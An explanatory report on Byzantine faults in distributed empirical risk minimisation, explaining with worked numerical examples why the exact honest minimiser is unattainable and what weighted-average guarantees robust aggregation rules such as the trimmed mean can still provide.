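# Byzantine faults in distributed empirical risk minimisation: why the exact minimiser is unattainable and what can still be guaranteed

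## Distributed empirical risk minimisation and Byzantine nodes

Empirical risk minimisation is the usual way to fit a model to data. It searches for the model with the lowest average loss over all the data, where the loss measures how badly a model does on a single data point. In the distributed version, the data sit on many machines, which train one model together without gathering the raw data in one place. *A survey on secure decentralized optimization and learning* (Liu, Bastianello and colleagues, 2024) mentions the predictive keyboards that Google trains on smartphones, and diagnostic models that several medical institutions train together.

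All of this relies on each machine working correctly, but hardware breaks, connections garble messages, and attackers take over devices. Computer scientists call a machine that may do anything *Byzantine*. The theory of Byzantine-robust learning is about what the other machines can still compute when a few are Byzantine and nobody knows which.

### Losses, risks and a running example

The model w is a vector of d parameters, and ℓ(w, z) is its loss on a data point z. If the data come from some probability distribution, the *statistical risk* of w is its expected loss under that distribution, R(w) = E[ℓ(w, z)]. The goal is to make this risk small, since it describes performance on unseen data. The distribution is unknown, so R(w) cannot be computed, and learning algorithms work with averages over samples instead.

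Suppose there are n machines, or *nodes*, and each holds m samples. The *local empirical risk* of node i is the average loss on its own samples:

Rᵢ(w) = (1/m) · Σ ℓ(w, z), where the sum runs over the m samples at node i.

The *pooled objective* is the average of these over all the nodes, (1/n) · (R₁(w) + … + Rₙ(w)), and its lowest point is the *pooled minimiser*. With m samples everywhere this is the model one would get by putting all nm samples on one computer. (If the nodes held different amounts of data, one would have to decide whether each node or each sample gets an equal say.)

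Estimating a mean is the simplest case, and it already shows nearly everything that goes wrong. Let w be a single number and take the squared loss ℓ(w, z) = ½(w − z)². The gradient of the loss, meaning its slope in w, is w − z. Averaged over a node's samples, it becomes w minus the mean of that node's data. So each node's local risk is a parabola whose lowest point is its own data mean, and the pooled minimiser is the average of the nodes' means. Take five nodes, and suppose the current guess is w = 10:

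| Node | Mean of its data | Gradient at w = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 11 | −1 |

The pooled minimiser is (4 + 5 + 7 + 8 + 11)/5 = 7.

### One round with a server and one without

Two architectures dominate the literature. In the first, a central server communicates with all n nodes, called workers, which do not communicate with each other. In each round of gradient descent, the server sends out the current model. Each worker computes the gradient of its local empirical risk at that model, often on a random batch of its samples to save time, and sends it back. The server averages the n gradients and moves the model a small step against the average. In the example, the average gradient is 15/5 = 3, so a step of size 1 takes the model from 10 to 7. This single step reaches the minimiser only because the loss is a simple parabola, whereas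 a neural network needs thousands of rounds.

Analyses usually assume that the server is honest. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) state this assumption in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* and note that replicating the server with standard techniques would remove the single point of failure.

The other architecture has no server. The nodes form a network, and each keeps its own copy of the model and exchanges it with its neighbours. In the gradient method that Fang, Yang and Bajwa (2019), in *BRIDGE*, take as their starting point, node j replaces its model wⱼ with

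Σ aⱼᵢ · wᵢ − ρ · ∇Rⱼ(wⱼ),

a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' models, minus a step of size ρ along its own gradient. If all five nodes start at 10, are all neighbours with equal weights, and use ρ = 0.1, node 1 moves to 9.4 and node 5 to 10.1. The averaging in the next round pulls everyone to 9.7, which is where a server taking the same step would have gone. With step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, the copies converge to one another and to the pooled minimiser.

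The names for these set-ups are inconsistent. Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019), in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, call the server version "distributed" and the serverless one "decentralized", and warn that other authors swap the two words. Liu and colleagues use "distributed" to mean serverless. It is therefore safer to check whether a set-up has a server than to rely on its name.

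### What a Byzantine node may do

The name "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes an army whose generals must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. The loyal generals follow the algorithm, but the traitors "may do anything they wish", including telling different things to different generals.

In distributed learning, a *Byzantine node* is one that may depart from the protocol in any way. *ByRDiE* (Yang and Bajwa, 2017) formally defines it as a node that, in at least one iteration, either updates its model by a rule other than the prescribed one or broadcasts something other than the prescribed value. An *honest node* follows the protocol with its true data. Theorists also assume that Byzantine nodes know the algorithm, see what the honest nodes send, and can coordinate. This is a pessimistic model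 of a fault such as a broken phone, but any guarantee that holds under it also covers that fault.

A *crash fault* is much milder than a Byzantine fault. The node works correctly until it stops, and after that it sends nothing. When rounds are synchronous, the server detects the missing message. In Blanchard and colleagues' approach, the server substitutes a zero vector, while in the 2017 paper *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, it can conclude that the silent machine is faulty.

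Data poisoning is a fault between crashing and fully Byzantine behaviour, in which a bad node follows the protocol but uses data that an attacker has corrupted. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) prove in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that Byzantine nodes can harm performance on unseen data strictly more than poisoned ones can. A Byzantine node can adapt to what it observes during the run, whereas a poisoned node's dataset is fixed in advance.

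The designer of the system chooses f, an upper limit on the number of Byzantine nodes. The actual number is usually unknown and may be smaller. Su and Vaidya (2015), in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, write φ for the actual number, with φ ≤ f, and Yang and colleagues describe the limit as typically crude. An algorithm designed to tolerate f = 1 must therefore behave well both when node 5 is corrupt and when all five nodes are honest but node 5 has unusual data.

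### One node against the average

Suppose an attacker controls node 5. The honest gradients at w = 10 are 6, 5, 3 and 2, and their sum is g = 16. Yang and colleagues show that the attacker can make the server compute any average g′ by sending n·g′ − g. The server adds this to g to get n·g′, then divides by n to get g′.

To drive the model from 10 to 100 with a step of size 1, the attacker needs g′ = −90, so node 5 sends 5 · (−90) − 16 = −466. The average is then (16 − 466)/5 = −90, and the new model is 10 + 90 = 100, even though the other four nodes behaved correctly. Hitting an exact target requires knowing g, but an attacker who only wants to wreck the training can send any huge number without knowing anything.

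Changing the weights does not help, because Blanchard and colleagues prove that if the server uses any linear combination of the messages with fixed non-zero weights, a single Byzantine node can make the result equal any vector it chooses. The node subtracts the others' weighted messages from its target vector, divides by its own weight, and sends the result. Setting that node's weight to zero would prevent this, but this requires identifying the Byzantine node.

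The serverless version is just as fragile, and the attack is simpler. Node 5 ignores the other nodes and broadcasts 100 in every round. Suppose there are no gradient steps and the four honest nodes start at 10, with equal weights. After one round of averaging they hold (4 · 10 + 100)/5 = 28, then 42.4, then about 53.9, approaching 100. Yang and colleagues add that if a second Byzantine node keeps repeating a different value, the honest nodes never agree.

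Robust aggregation begins with the idea that a server should discard an obvious outlier, such as −466 among numbers like 6 and 3, but doing this reliably is harder than it looks. Instead of averaging, the server could pick the single message with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that this rule tolerates one Byzantine node but not two. If the attacker also controls a sixth node, node 5 can send −466 as before, which pulls the mean far from the honest messages, and node 6 can send −90, which is exactly the mean of all six. The mean always has the smallest total squared distance to a set of points, so the server picks node 6's message and the model goes to 100 again.

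### The trimmed mean

A better rule removes extreme values before averaging. For single numbers, the *trimmed mean*, as *Phocas* (2018) defines it, drops the f largest and f smallest of the n values and averages the remaining n − 2f, which requires n > 2f. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) trims a fixed fraction from each end instead of a fixed count. For vectors, the *coordinate-wise trimmed mean* applies the rule separately to each coordinate, so a node's value may be dropped in one coordinate and kept in another.

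With f = 1 and the numbers from the attack, the server receives 6, 5, 3, 2 and −466. It drops −466 and also 6, which came from an honest node, and averages 5, 3 and 2 to get 3.33. The model moves from 10 to 6.67. The four honest nodes alone would have moved it to 6.

Node 5 cannot do much more damage than this by sending a different value. If a Byzantine value lies above every honest value, it is among the f largest and the server deletes it. The server likewise deletes a Byzantine value below every honest value. Every remaining value therefore lies within the range of the honest values. With these four honest nodes, the trimmed gradient always falls between 3.33 and 4.67, so the model lands between 5.33 and 6.67, and further rounds do not widen that interval. With the two colluding nodes from above and f = 2, the rule keeps only 3 and 2 and the model goes to 7.5, which is further off but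 still inside the range of the honest data.

Trimming can introduce error even when nobody attacks. Suppose node 5 is honest and sends its true gradient, −1. The trimmed mean drops −1 and 6, and the model again goes to 6.67, while plain averaging would have found the correct value, 7.

Yang and colleagues saw both effects when they trained a small neural network to classify CIFAR-10 images, with the data spread over 20 nodes. With no faulty nodes, every robust rule they tried did worse than plain averaging, although the trimmed mean lost very little. When four nodes sent random vectors, with large entries in every second round, plain averaging collapsed, while the robust rules only got worse. They tested just this one attack, which they picked because it seemed the most damaging to all the rules at once, and they describe finding the best attack strategy as an open problem. According to Yin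 and colleagues, a few Byzantine machines can cause a significant loss even with moderate values that are hard to detect.

### Which minimiser counts as exact

"Correct" can refer to three models. The pooled minimiser minimises the average of all n nodes' local risks and equals 7 in the example. The *honest minimiser* minimises the average of only the honest nodes' local risks, which gives (4 + 5 + 7 + 8)/4 = 6 if node 5 is Byzantine. The *statistical minimiser* minimises the statistical risk. In the example it is the true mean of the distribution, which nobody knows.

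The pooled minimiser, which was the goal before any node failed, depends on the data at node 5, and the only evidence about those data is what node 5 reports. Suppose the attacker has it send 7 instead of −466. An honest node would send the same gradient if its data averaged 3, and an outlier test would be unlikely to flag it, because 7 is close to the honest gradient of 6. Node 5 may hold data with mean 11 and be lying, the attacker may have planted data with mean 3, or the node may hold no data at all. In the second case the attacker has shaped the "true" pooled objective, and in the third that objective does not exist.

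*Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* rules those cases out by assuming that Byzantine machines can send anything but cannot corrupt their stored data. The pooled minimiser is then well defined, but it is still unattainable because computing it requires the value 11, which only node 5 has and may never reveal.

The field therefore aims at the honest minimiser. Fang and colleagues call the problem over the honest nodes alone "the best one could hope for". Gupta and Vaidya (2020), in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, call it a reasonable goal, and Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, adopt it because a Byzantine worker's data may be unreliable or adversarial. If a hospital's computer is faulty, the honest minimiser leaves out its patients, who may be unlike anyone else's. But the goal does not depend on anything the Byzantine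 nodes report. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) reserves the term *exact fault-tolerance* for algorithms that output the honest minimiser, and this report uses "exact" in that sense from here on.

Unlike the honest minimiser, the statistical minimiser can only be approached, even by a fault-free system. If all samples come from one distribution with standard deviation σ, the mean of one node's data typically misses the true mean by about σ/√m, and the average over four honest nodes misses it by half as much. An algorithm can therefore fail to return the honest minimiser and still estimate the true mean about as well as the honest minimiser does. If the nodes' data come from different distributions, there is no single true mean to estimate, so Boudou and colleagues instead aim to minimise the average of the honest nodes' expected losses.

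In the example, an exact algorithm would return 6 when node 5 is Byzantine and 7 when it is honest. Averaging lets the attacker choose the result, and the trimmed mean is two thirds too high in the first case and one third too low in the second. But these are only two rules, and the proof that averaging fails covers only linear combinations of the messages. A server could instead ask each node for its entire loss function, compare the answers, and try to identify the Byzantine nodes before computing anything. The results so far don't settle whether a rule of this kind could return the honest minimiser every time.

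## Why one faulty node makes the exact minimiser unattainable

Suppose the five nodes of the running example hand all their data to the server, which knows that at most one node is Byzantine. As before, the honest minimiser is 6 if node 5 is Byzantine and 7 if all five nodes are honest. If node 1 is Byzantine, it is (5 + 7 + 8 + 11)/4 = 7.75. The server sees the same five datasets in all three cases, so it has to give the same answer, which can be right in only one of them.

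Su and Vaidya turned this observation into a theorem about all algorithms, including those that exchange messages for as long as they like.

### The theorem

The setting has n nodes and no server. The network is *complete*, meaning every node can send messages directly to every other node. It is also *synchronous*, meaning messages arrive in rounds of known length, so the other nodes can tell a dead node from a slow one. At most f nodes are Byzantine, and n > 3f. Each node i starts with a loss function hᵢ(w) of a single number w, known only to that node. In machine learning, hᵢ is the node's local empirical risk.

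Each loss function must be *admissible*, meaning that it is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and has a continuous derivative and a non-empty, bounded set of minimisers. An algorithm solves the problem if, for all admissible losses and any behaviour of the Byzantine nodes, the honest nodes all end with the same number and this number minimises the average of their losses. Theorem 1 states that no algorithm solves the problem when f is at least 1.

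Most of these conditions make the problem easier. An algorithm that worked with late messages, missing links or non-convex losses would also work under these conditions, so the theorem rules it out too.

### The proof, step by step

The proof needs the fact that the minimisers of any weighted average of convex functions, with no negative weights, lie between the smallest and largest of the individual minimisers. To the left of all the individual minimisers, every function slopes downwards, so the average does too and can't have a minimum there. The same argument works on the right.

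Now give node 1 the loss (w + 1)², node n the loss (w − 1)², and every node i in between the loss w² + i. The individual minimisers are −1, 1 and 0. The constants i shift the curves up without moving their minimisers, so the rest of the argument ignores them. Consider two runs of the same algorithm:

- In run A, node n is Byzantine. It nevertheless follows the algorithm to the letter, exactly as an honest node with the loss (w − 1)² would.
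- In run B, node 1 is Byzantine, and it behaves exactly like an honest node with the loss (w + 1)².

Every node sends the same messages in run A as in run B. Nodes 2 to n − 1 are honest in both runs, and since n is at least 4, there are at least two of them. They start with the same losses and receive the same messages, so they must produce the same output in both runs. Computer scientists call two such runs *indistinguishable executions*.

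Suppose the algorithm is correct. In run A the honest minimisers are −1 and 0, so by the fact above the output lies between −1 and 0. In run B it lies between 0 and 1. The only number in both intervals is 0, so the nodes output 0 in both runs. But the slopes of the honest losses must add up to zero at a minimum, and at 0 they add up to 2 in run A, all of it from node 1, and to −2 in run B. The output is therefore wrong in both runs, which contradicts the assumption.

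### Four nodes in numbers

With four nodes the losses are (w + 1)², w², w² and (w − 1)². If node 4 is Byzantine, the slope of the honest sum is 2(w + 1) + 2w + 2w = 6w + 2, which is zero at w = −1/3. The other cases work the same way:

| Byzantine node | Honest losses | Honest minimiser |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | (w + 1)², w², w² | −1/3 |
| 1 | w², w², (w − 1)² | 1/3 |
| 2 or 3 | (w + 1)², w², (w − 1)² | 0 |
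| none | all four | 0 |

The top two answers are 2/3 apart, so any output misses at least one of them by at least 1/3. The output 0 misses each by exactly 1/3, so no rule can have a smaller worst-case error in this example. The trimmed mean with f = 1 reaches 0 because it always drops the gradients of nodes 1 and 4 and descends using the other two.

With n nodes, the honest minimiser is −1/(n − 1) in run A and 1/(n − 1) in run B, so the unavoidable error is 1/(n − 1), or 0.01 for 101 nodes. The error shrinks as honest nodes are added, provided the number of Byzantine nodes doesn't grow along with them, but it never reaches zero. If f nodes are at −1, f are at 1 and the rest are at 0, the same calculation gives an unavoidable error of f/(n − f). If a tenth of all nodes may be Byzantine, that error is 1/9, however large the network.

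The error also depends on how far apart the losses' minimisers are. Moving the outer minimisers from −1 and 1 to −1000 and 1000 raises the four-node error to 333. The theorem only rules out exact answers, but this stretching shows that no fixed tolerance is achievable for all admissible losses either.

### The example as data

Ordinary data can produce the losses used in the proof. With the squared loss ½(w − z)² from the running example, suppose node 1 holds the samples −2 and 0, node 2 holds −1 and 1, node 3 holds −3 and 3, and node 4 holds 0 and 2. The data means are −1, 0, 0 and 1. Each local risk is ½(w − mean)² plus half the variance of the node's data, so the variance terms correspond to the constants i. Node 4's data do not look suspicious, since both samples fall within the range of node 3's.

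If these were four clinics measuring how a drug changes blood pressure, the correct answer would be a fall of 1/3 when clinic 4 has made up its data and a rise of 1/3 when clinic 1 has. The clinics could not tell whether the drug lowers or raises blood pressure.

Liu (2021), in *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning*, notes that the impossibility for one parameter carries over to any number of parameters. A linear regression with d features, in which every node holds d samples, shows why. Sample j has a 1 in feature j and zeros elsewhere. All labels are 0, except that the label of sample 1 is −1 at node 1 and 1 at node 4. Each node's squared error is then a sum of d parabolas, one per parameter, and the four nodes' parabolas for parameter 1 are those from the one-parameter example. An algorithm that solved this regression exactly would therefore also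 solve the one-parameter problem.

A neural network's loss is not convex, so the proof does not apply to it as written. But the argument only requires one set of n datasets for which the loss without node 1's data and the loss without node n's data have no minimiser in common.

### The faulty node breaks no rule

The Byzantine node in this proof follows the protocol and lies only about its data. It uses none of a Byzantine node's other powers, such as sending different messages to different nodes, colluding, or sending extreme values. The attack is therefore a form of data poisoning, which is also the realistic attack when a company trains on what its users type and click.

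Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, point out that a poisoner is harder to catch than a node that sends false gradients, because it can publish its whole dataset and prove that it did every calculation correctly. In their setting, each user trains a personal model alongside a shared one, the losses are convex, and any user who supplies enough honest data is guaranteed a personal model that fits. They show that if false gradients that converge over time can drive the shared model to some target, then a made-up dataset can bring it as close to that target as the attacker wishes. The attack relies on the same guarantee that benefits honest users. Poisoning is therefore enough to make the exact minimiser unattainable. Boudou and colleagues found that Byzantine nodes can do strictly more harm than poisoned ones,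 but their finding concerns performance on unseen data in a different setting, so the two results are consistent.

Including node 4's data in the target does not make the exact minimiser attainable, even if those data are genuine and the node follows the protocol. The target would then be the pooled minimiser, which is also unattainable because a Byzantine node may never reveal its true data. *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Optimization of Multi-Dimensional Functions* (2020) abandons the pooled problem for the same reason.

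An algorithm that trusts all reports can have an error larger than 1/3. Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016) prove in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes* that if an algorithm finds the pooled minimiser whenever all nodes are honest, a single Byzantine node can undetectably steer it to any value. The node picks a target, adds up the slopes of the other nodes' losses there, and pretends to hold a convex loss whose slope at the target cancels that sum.

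In the running example, suppose node 5 is trying to move the answer to 100. The slopes of the other four losses at 100 are 96, 95, 93 and 92, which sum to 376. Node 5 therefore needs a slope of −376 there, which data with a mean of 476 would give. At w = 10, an honest node with such data would send the gradient 10 − 476 = −466, the same message that looked like an obvious forgery when it made the averaging server fail earlier. The trimmed mean resists this attack only because it is not exact in the fault-free case, where it returned 6.67 instead of 7. Sundaram and Gharesifard call this a trade-off between optimality and resilience.

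### Escapes that do not work

Adding a trusted server, which the theorem assumes is absent, would not help, because the server could not tell run A from run B any more than nodes 2 to n − 1 can. *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (Lindell and Pinkas, 2009) describes an ideal world with an even stronger helper, an incorruptible outsider who receives every party's input, computes the result and returns it. Even there, corrupted parties can choose their own inputs. A secure protocol aims to be as good as this ideal world, so it guarantees a correct calculation on the inputs that the parties supply, which are identical in runs A and B.

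Signed messages prevent a Byzantine node from misquoting an honest one, but the impossibility proof does not rely on misquoting. A signature proves who sent a dataset, but not that the dataset is true.

Even unlimited computing power would not help, because the proof does not depend on limiting it. The honest nodes lack information, and they cannot compute two different outputs from identical messages. The theorem still applies if every node broadcasts a complete description of its loss function, as in one of Su and Vaidya's algorithms, which was built for a weaker goal. Questioning node 4 over many rounds also fails, because it can answer every question as an honest owner of its claimed data would. Knowing that exactly one node is Byzantine doesn't help either, since that is true in both runs.

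A randomised algorithm can't guarantee the exact minimiser either. The honest nodes have the same information in both runs, so they output −1/3 with the same probability p in both, and 1/3 with the same probability q. Since p + q ≤ 1, p and q can't both exceed one half, so in at least one run the algorithm is right at most half the time. Randomising does not reduce the average error either, which is still at least 1/3 in at least one run.

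The chance of finding the exact minimiser is lower when all the datasets differ. In the five-node example, leaving out each node in turn gives 7.75, 7.5, 7, 6.75 and 6, so at least one of these values is returned with probability at most one fifth when it is the correct answer. More nodes would bring the candidates closer together, but there would also be more of them.

### Why more nodes solve agreement but not this

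Without a server, the honest nodes must also agree with one another, even though Byzantine nodes may send different messages to different nodes. This problem is separate from Theorem 1. Lamport and colleagues proved that with unsigned messages, agreement is possible only if more than two-thirds of the nodes are honest, that is, n > 3f.

"The Byzantine Generals Problem" uses indistinguishable executions to show that three generals cannot reach agreement if one may be a traitor. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be his. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 claims to have heard "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. The commander may be loyal, so Lieutenant 1 has to attack. By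 the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants act differently. The result extends to 3f generals with f traitors, because three generals could each simulate f of them and so reach agreement despite one traitor, which is impossible.

A fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant compares the order he received with what the other two say they received and follows the majority, so one liar among the lieutenants is outvoted. Signing the orders removes the bound.

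An algorithm that solves Su and Vaidya's problem can also solve Byzantine agreement, in which each node holds a bit, 0 or 1, and the nodes want to agree on a bit. Node i, holding bit aᵢ, takes the loss (w − aᵢ)², and after running the optimisation algorithm all nodes round the common output to a whole number. If all honest nodes hold the same bit, the output is that bit, and otherwise they still agree on 0 or 1. Agreement requires n > 3f, so the optimisation algorithm does too, unless the nodes have a broadcast channel, which delivers every message identically to everyone and lowers the requirement to n ≥ 2f + 1. Su and Vaidya assume n > 3f in Theorem 1 so that a shortage of nodes can't be the cause of the failure.

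Adding nodes solves the generals' problem because the dispute is over what the commander said, and the other lieutenants heard him. In Theorem 1 the dispute is over the data at node 4, which no other node has seen. More honest nodes would add more datasets, but still no node that had seen node 4's data. Lamport and colleagues recognised this limit in their own solution, which only ensures that all processors use the same input, even if a broken device supplied a meaningless one. For important inputs they recommend several separate devices, such as redundant radars in a missile defence system.

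### How the result entered machine learning

Yang and Bajwa brought the theorem into decentralised learning. In *ByRDiE*, they state the empirical risk minimisation problem over all nodes, with a regulariser (a penalty that discourages extreme parameters), and say that solving it is "infeasible when b ≥ 1", where b is their symbol for f. They cite Su and Vaidya's report as evidence. Their claim is about the pooled minimiser, whereas Theorem 1 is about the honest one, but neither is attainable.

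A more important difference is that Su and Vaidya allow the nodes any convex losses, whereas Yang and Bajwa assume that all training samples come independently from one distribution. The exact minimiser is still unattainable under this assumption, because the eight samples in the four-node example could all be draws from a single normal distribution, and a Byzantine node can invent samples that look like such draws. But as honest nodes collect more samples, their data means get closer to the true mean, so it matters less which plausible dataset the algorithm should have left out. Yang and Bajwa therefore aim instead for the honest nodes to agree on a model that approaches the statistical minimiser as the number of samples per node grows.

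### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 concerns algorithms that must give an exact answer for every set of admissible losses, and an algorithm may succeed if either requirement is relaxed. Approximate answers are possible if there is a limit on how much the honest nodes' losses can differ. The stretched example, with an error of 333, shows that some such limit is necessary, and *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) calls robustness unachievable without one.

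The exact minimiser may also be attainable for special families of losses. Su and Vaidya (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Optimization*, observe that their impossibility results rely on functions chosen to be hard, and might fail if the losses have additional structure. For example, if all honest nodes' losses have the same single minimiser, leaving out one honest node by mistake does not change the minimiser. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) describes the extreme case in which the honest nodes do not differ at all, so they can detect and exclude a Byzantine node that deviates.

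In 2015, Su and Vaidya kept all admissible losses and weakened the goal instead. They asked for a minimiser of some weighted average of the honest losses, in which up to f honest nodes may have zero weight. In the four-node example, the output 0 now counts as correct in both runs, because in run A it minimises an average that gives node 1 zero weight, and in run B it minimises one that gives node 4 zero weight.

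## Minimising a weighted average of the honest losses

Write H for the set of honest nodes and |H| for their number. Under the weaker goal that Su and Vaidya set in 2015, all honest nodes must output the same number w, and w must minimise

Σ αᵢ · hᵢ(w), where the sum runs over the nodes i in H,

for some weights αᵢ that are non-negative and add up to 1. The losses of Byzantine nodes do not appear in the sum. Equal weights would give the honest minimiser, but other weights are acceptable too, and the nodes need not know them.

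In the running example, a weighted average of the squared losses is minimised at the weighted average of the data means. If node 5 is Byzantine, the other four nodes have means of 4, 5, 7 and 8. Weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 give a minimiser of 6.7, while the honest minimiser is 6.

### Why counting the weights matters

For a model with one parameter, every minimiser of a weighted average lies between the smallest and the largest honest minimiser, as in the proof of Theorem 1. Conversely, every number in that range minimises some weighted average. At any such number, the loss of the honest node with the smallest minimiser has a slope of at least zero, and the loss of the one with the largest has a slope of at most zero, so some pair of weights makes the two slopes cancel. If the slopes are 3 and −1, for example, the weights are 1/4 and 3/4. In one dimension, therefore, the goal is just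 for the output to lie in that range.

This stops an attacker from moving the answer to 100, but it is a weak requirement. In the running example, the output 8 would satisfy it, with all the weight on node 4 and none on the other three honest nodes. The nodes could also meet it without optimising anything together, by broadcasting their own minimisers, dropping the f smallest and the f largest, and averaging the rest.

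Su and Vaidya therefore also require at least γ of the weights to exceed a threshold β. In an example from their 2020 paper, the model w is a number between −1 and 1, and node 4 is Byzantine. Node 1 has the loss ½w², node 2's loss is zero from 0 to 1 and rises to the left of 0, and node 3's loss is zero from −1 to 0 and rises to the right of 0. If one honest node could carry all the weight, every number from −1 to 1 would be a correct answer. If at least two honest nodes must have positive weight, the only correct answer is 0.

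### No algorithm can use every honest node

Ideally all |H| weights would be positive, but Su and Vaidya's Theorem 2 shows that no algorithm can guarantee that more than |H| − f of them are.

The proof again uses indistinguishable executions. Take seven nodes with f = 2. Nodes 1 and 2 have the losses (w − 1)² and (w − 2)², and nodes 3 to 7 have (w − 3)². If nodes 1 and 2 are Byzantine but follow the protocol with these losses, every honest loss has its minimum at 3, so the output must be 3. Nodes 3 to 7 receive the same messages when nodes 1 and 2 are honest, so the output is 3 in that case too. At w = 3 the slopes of nodes 1 and 2 are 4 and 2, and the others are zero. The weighted slopes can only add up to zero if nodes 1 and 2 have zero weight.

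In this run, two of the seven nodes get zero weight because of the designer's choice of f, although all seven are honest. A designer who allows for ten Byzantine nodes risks ignoring ten honest ones even if no node is ever faulty.

The same argument works when some nodes actually are Byzantine. Suppose nodes 6 and 7 have minimisers at 6 and 7 instead of 3. If they are the Byzantine nodes, the output must lie between 1 and 3. If nodes 1 and 2 are Byzantine instead, it must lie between 3 and 7. The output must lie in both intervals, so it is again 3, and nodes 1 and 2 therefore have zero weight when they are honest. Only three of the five honest nodes, or |H| − f, then have positive weight.

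### An algorithm that reaches the limit

Su and Vaidya's Algorithm 1 achieves |H| − f positive weights whenever n > 3f. It has two steps:

1. Every node sends a complete description of its loss to all the others by *Byzantine broadcast*, a protocol which ensures that all honest nodes receive the same thing even if the sender is Byzantine. If a node sends nothing usable, the others substitute a default loss.
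2. For each number w, every node takes the n slopes at w and drops the f largest positive ones and the f most negative ones. If there are fewer than f on either side, it drops all of those. It outputs a w at which the remaining slopes add up to zero.

Such a w always exists. Suppose each loss has a single minimiser, and sort the nodes by their minimisers. At the (f + 1)-th smallest minimiser, at most f nodes have positive slopes, and the algorithm drops them all, so the sum of the remaining slopes is zero or negative. Likewise, at the (f + 1)-th largest minimiser, the sum is zero or positive. The sum changes continuously and never decreases as w grows, so it equals zero at some w between these two minimisers, inclusive. Since all honest nodes hold the same n losses and apply the same rule, they also agree on the output.

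On the running example with truthful reports, the algorithm drops nodes 1 and 5 and finds the point where the slopes of nodes 2, 3 and 4 sum to zero. This point is (5 + 7 + 8)/3 = 6.67, which gradient descent with the trimmed mean also reached earlier. Su and Vaidya's Algorithm 2, which always drops exactly f slopes from each end, is the trimmed mean applied to whole loss functions, and it has the same guarantee.

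### Where the guarantee comes from

Su and Vaidya prove that the output minimises a weighted average of the honest losses in which at least |H| − f weights are no smaller than 1/(2(|H| − f)). The proof is difficult because a Byzantine node can report a loss moderate enough not to be trimmed, and the weights on the honest losses must then account for its influence.

Suppose node 5 claims a data mean of 7.5. The algorithm now outputs 6.5, where the five slopes are 2.5, 1.5, −0.5, −1 and −1.5. It drops 2.5 and −1.5, and the other three sum to zero. The Byzantine slope, −1, is kept, but it lies between the two dropped honest slopes and equals one eighth of 2.5 plus seven eighths of −1.5. Replacing the Byzantine loss with that mixture of the losses of nodes 1 and 4 leaves only honest losses in the sum, with weights of 1/24, 1/3, 1/3 and 7/24 for nodes 1 to 4. The average of the honest means with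 these weights is 6.5, which matches the algorithm's output.

This replacement always works. If k Byzantine slopes survive, at most f − k of the f slopes at either end are Byzantine, so each end contains at least k honest ones. The sum of the surviving Byzantine slopes is a weighted average of two sums, one of k honest slopes from the top and one of k from the bottom. One of these has a weight of at least one half, which explains the 2 in the formula.

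Because the weights add up to 1, |H| − f of them can't all exceed 1/(|H| − f), so the guarantee is within a factor of two of the best possible. Su and Vaidya also prove that, under the same algorithm, |H| − f of the weights are at least 1/n. With 100 nodes, ten of them Byzantine and f = 10, at least 80 of the 90 honest nodes have a weight of 1/100 or more, which is at least 90% of the 1/90 they would have under equal weights. The other ten honest nodes may have a weight of zero.

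### What the guarantee leaves out

In the four-node example, the losses (w + 1)², w², w² and (w − 1)² have slopes 2, 0, 0 and −2 at 0. Algorithm 1 drops the 2 and the −2 and outputs 0, meaning that the drug has no effect. If node 4 is Byzantine, the weights of the three honest nodes are 0, 1/2 and 1/2. The algorithm has ignored node 1, the clinic that found that the drug lowered blood pressure. Equal weights would have given −1/3. No weighted average of the honest losses that is minimised at 0 can give node 1 a positive weight, because it is the only honest node whose slope there isn't zero.

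By Su and Vaidya's standard, that answer is correct, and it would still be correct if the outer minimisers were −1000 and 1000 and the honest minimiser were −333. The weighted guarantee limits the distance between the answer and the honest minimiser only because both lie within the range of the honest nodes' own minimisers, so the error can be large if those are far apart.

The nodes also never learn the weights, which depend on who is Byzantine. In the four-node example, node 1 has no weight in the output 0 if node 4 is Byzantine, but if no node is, all four weights can be 1/4. Node 1 can see that the algorithm dropped its slope, but not whether its loss has any weight. An outsider who knows which nodes are honest can use the weights to describe the output, though usually several sets of weights fit equally well.

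An attacker, however, can influence the weights. In the running example, node 5 can move the output anywhere between 5.33 and 6.67 by changing the mean it reports. An output of 5.33 amounts to ignoring node 4, and 6.67 to ignoring node 1.

Even without an attack, the node most likely to lose its weight is an honest one with unusual data. A hospital whose patients differ from everyone else's will have the most extreme slope round after round, and trimming removes it for the same reason that it removes a liar. Su and Vaidya regard the structure of the weights as crucial when the nodes' data do not come from one distribution. (If they do, any large group of honest nodes leads to nearly the same model, and unknown weights do little harm.)

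### Sending slopes instead of whole losses

Algorithm 1 is mainly a tool for proofs. It requires sending complete loss functions, which often amounts to sending the data, and distributed learning is meant to avoid that. Su and Vaidya call the algorithm "not necessarily practical", and their other algorithms exchange less information.

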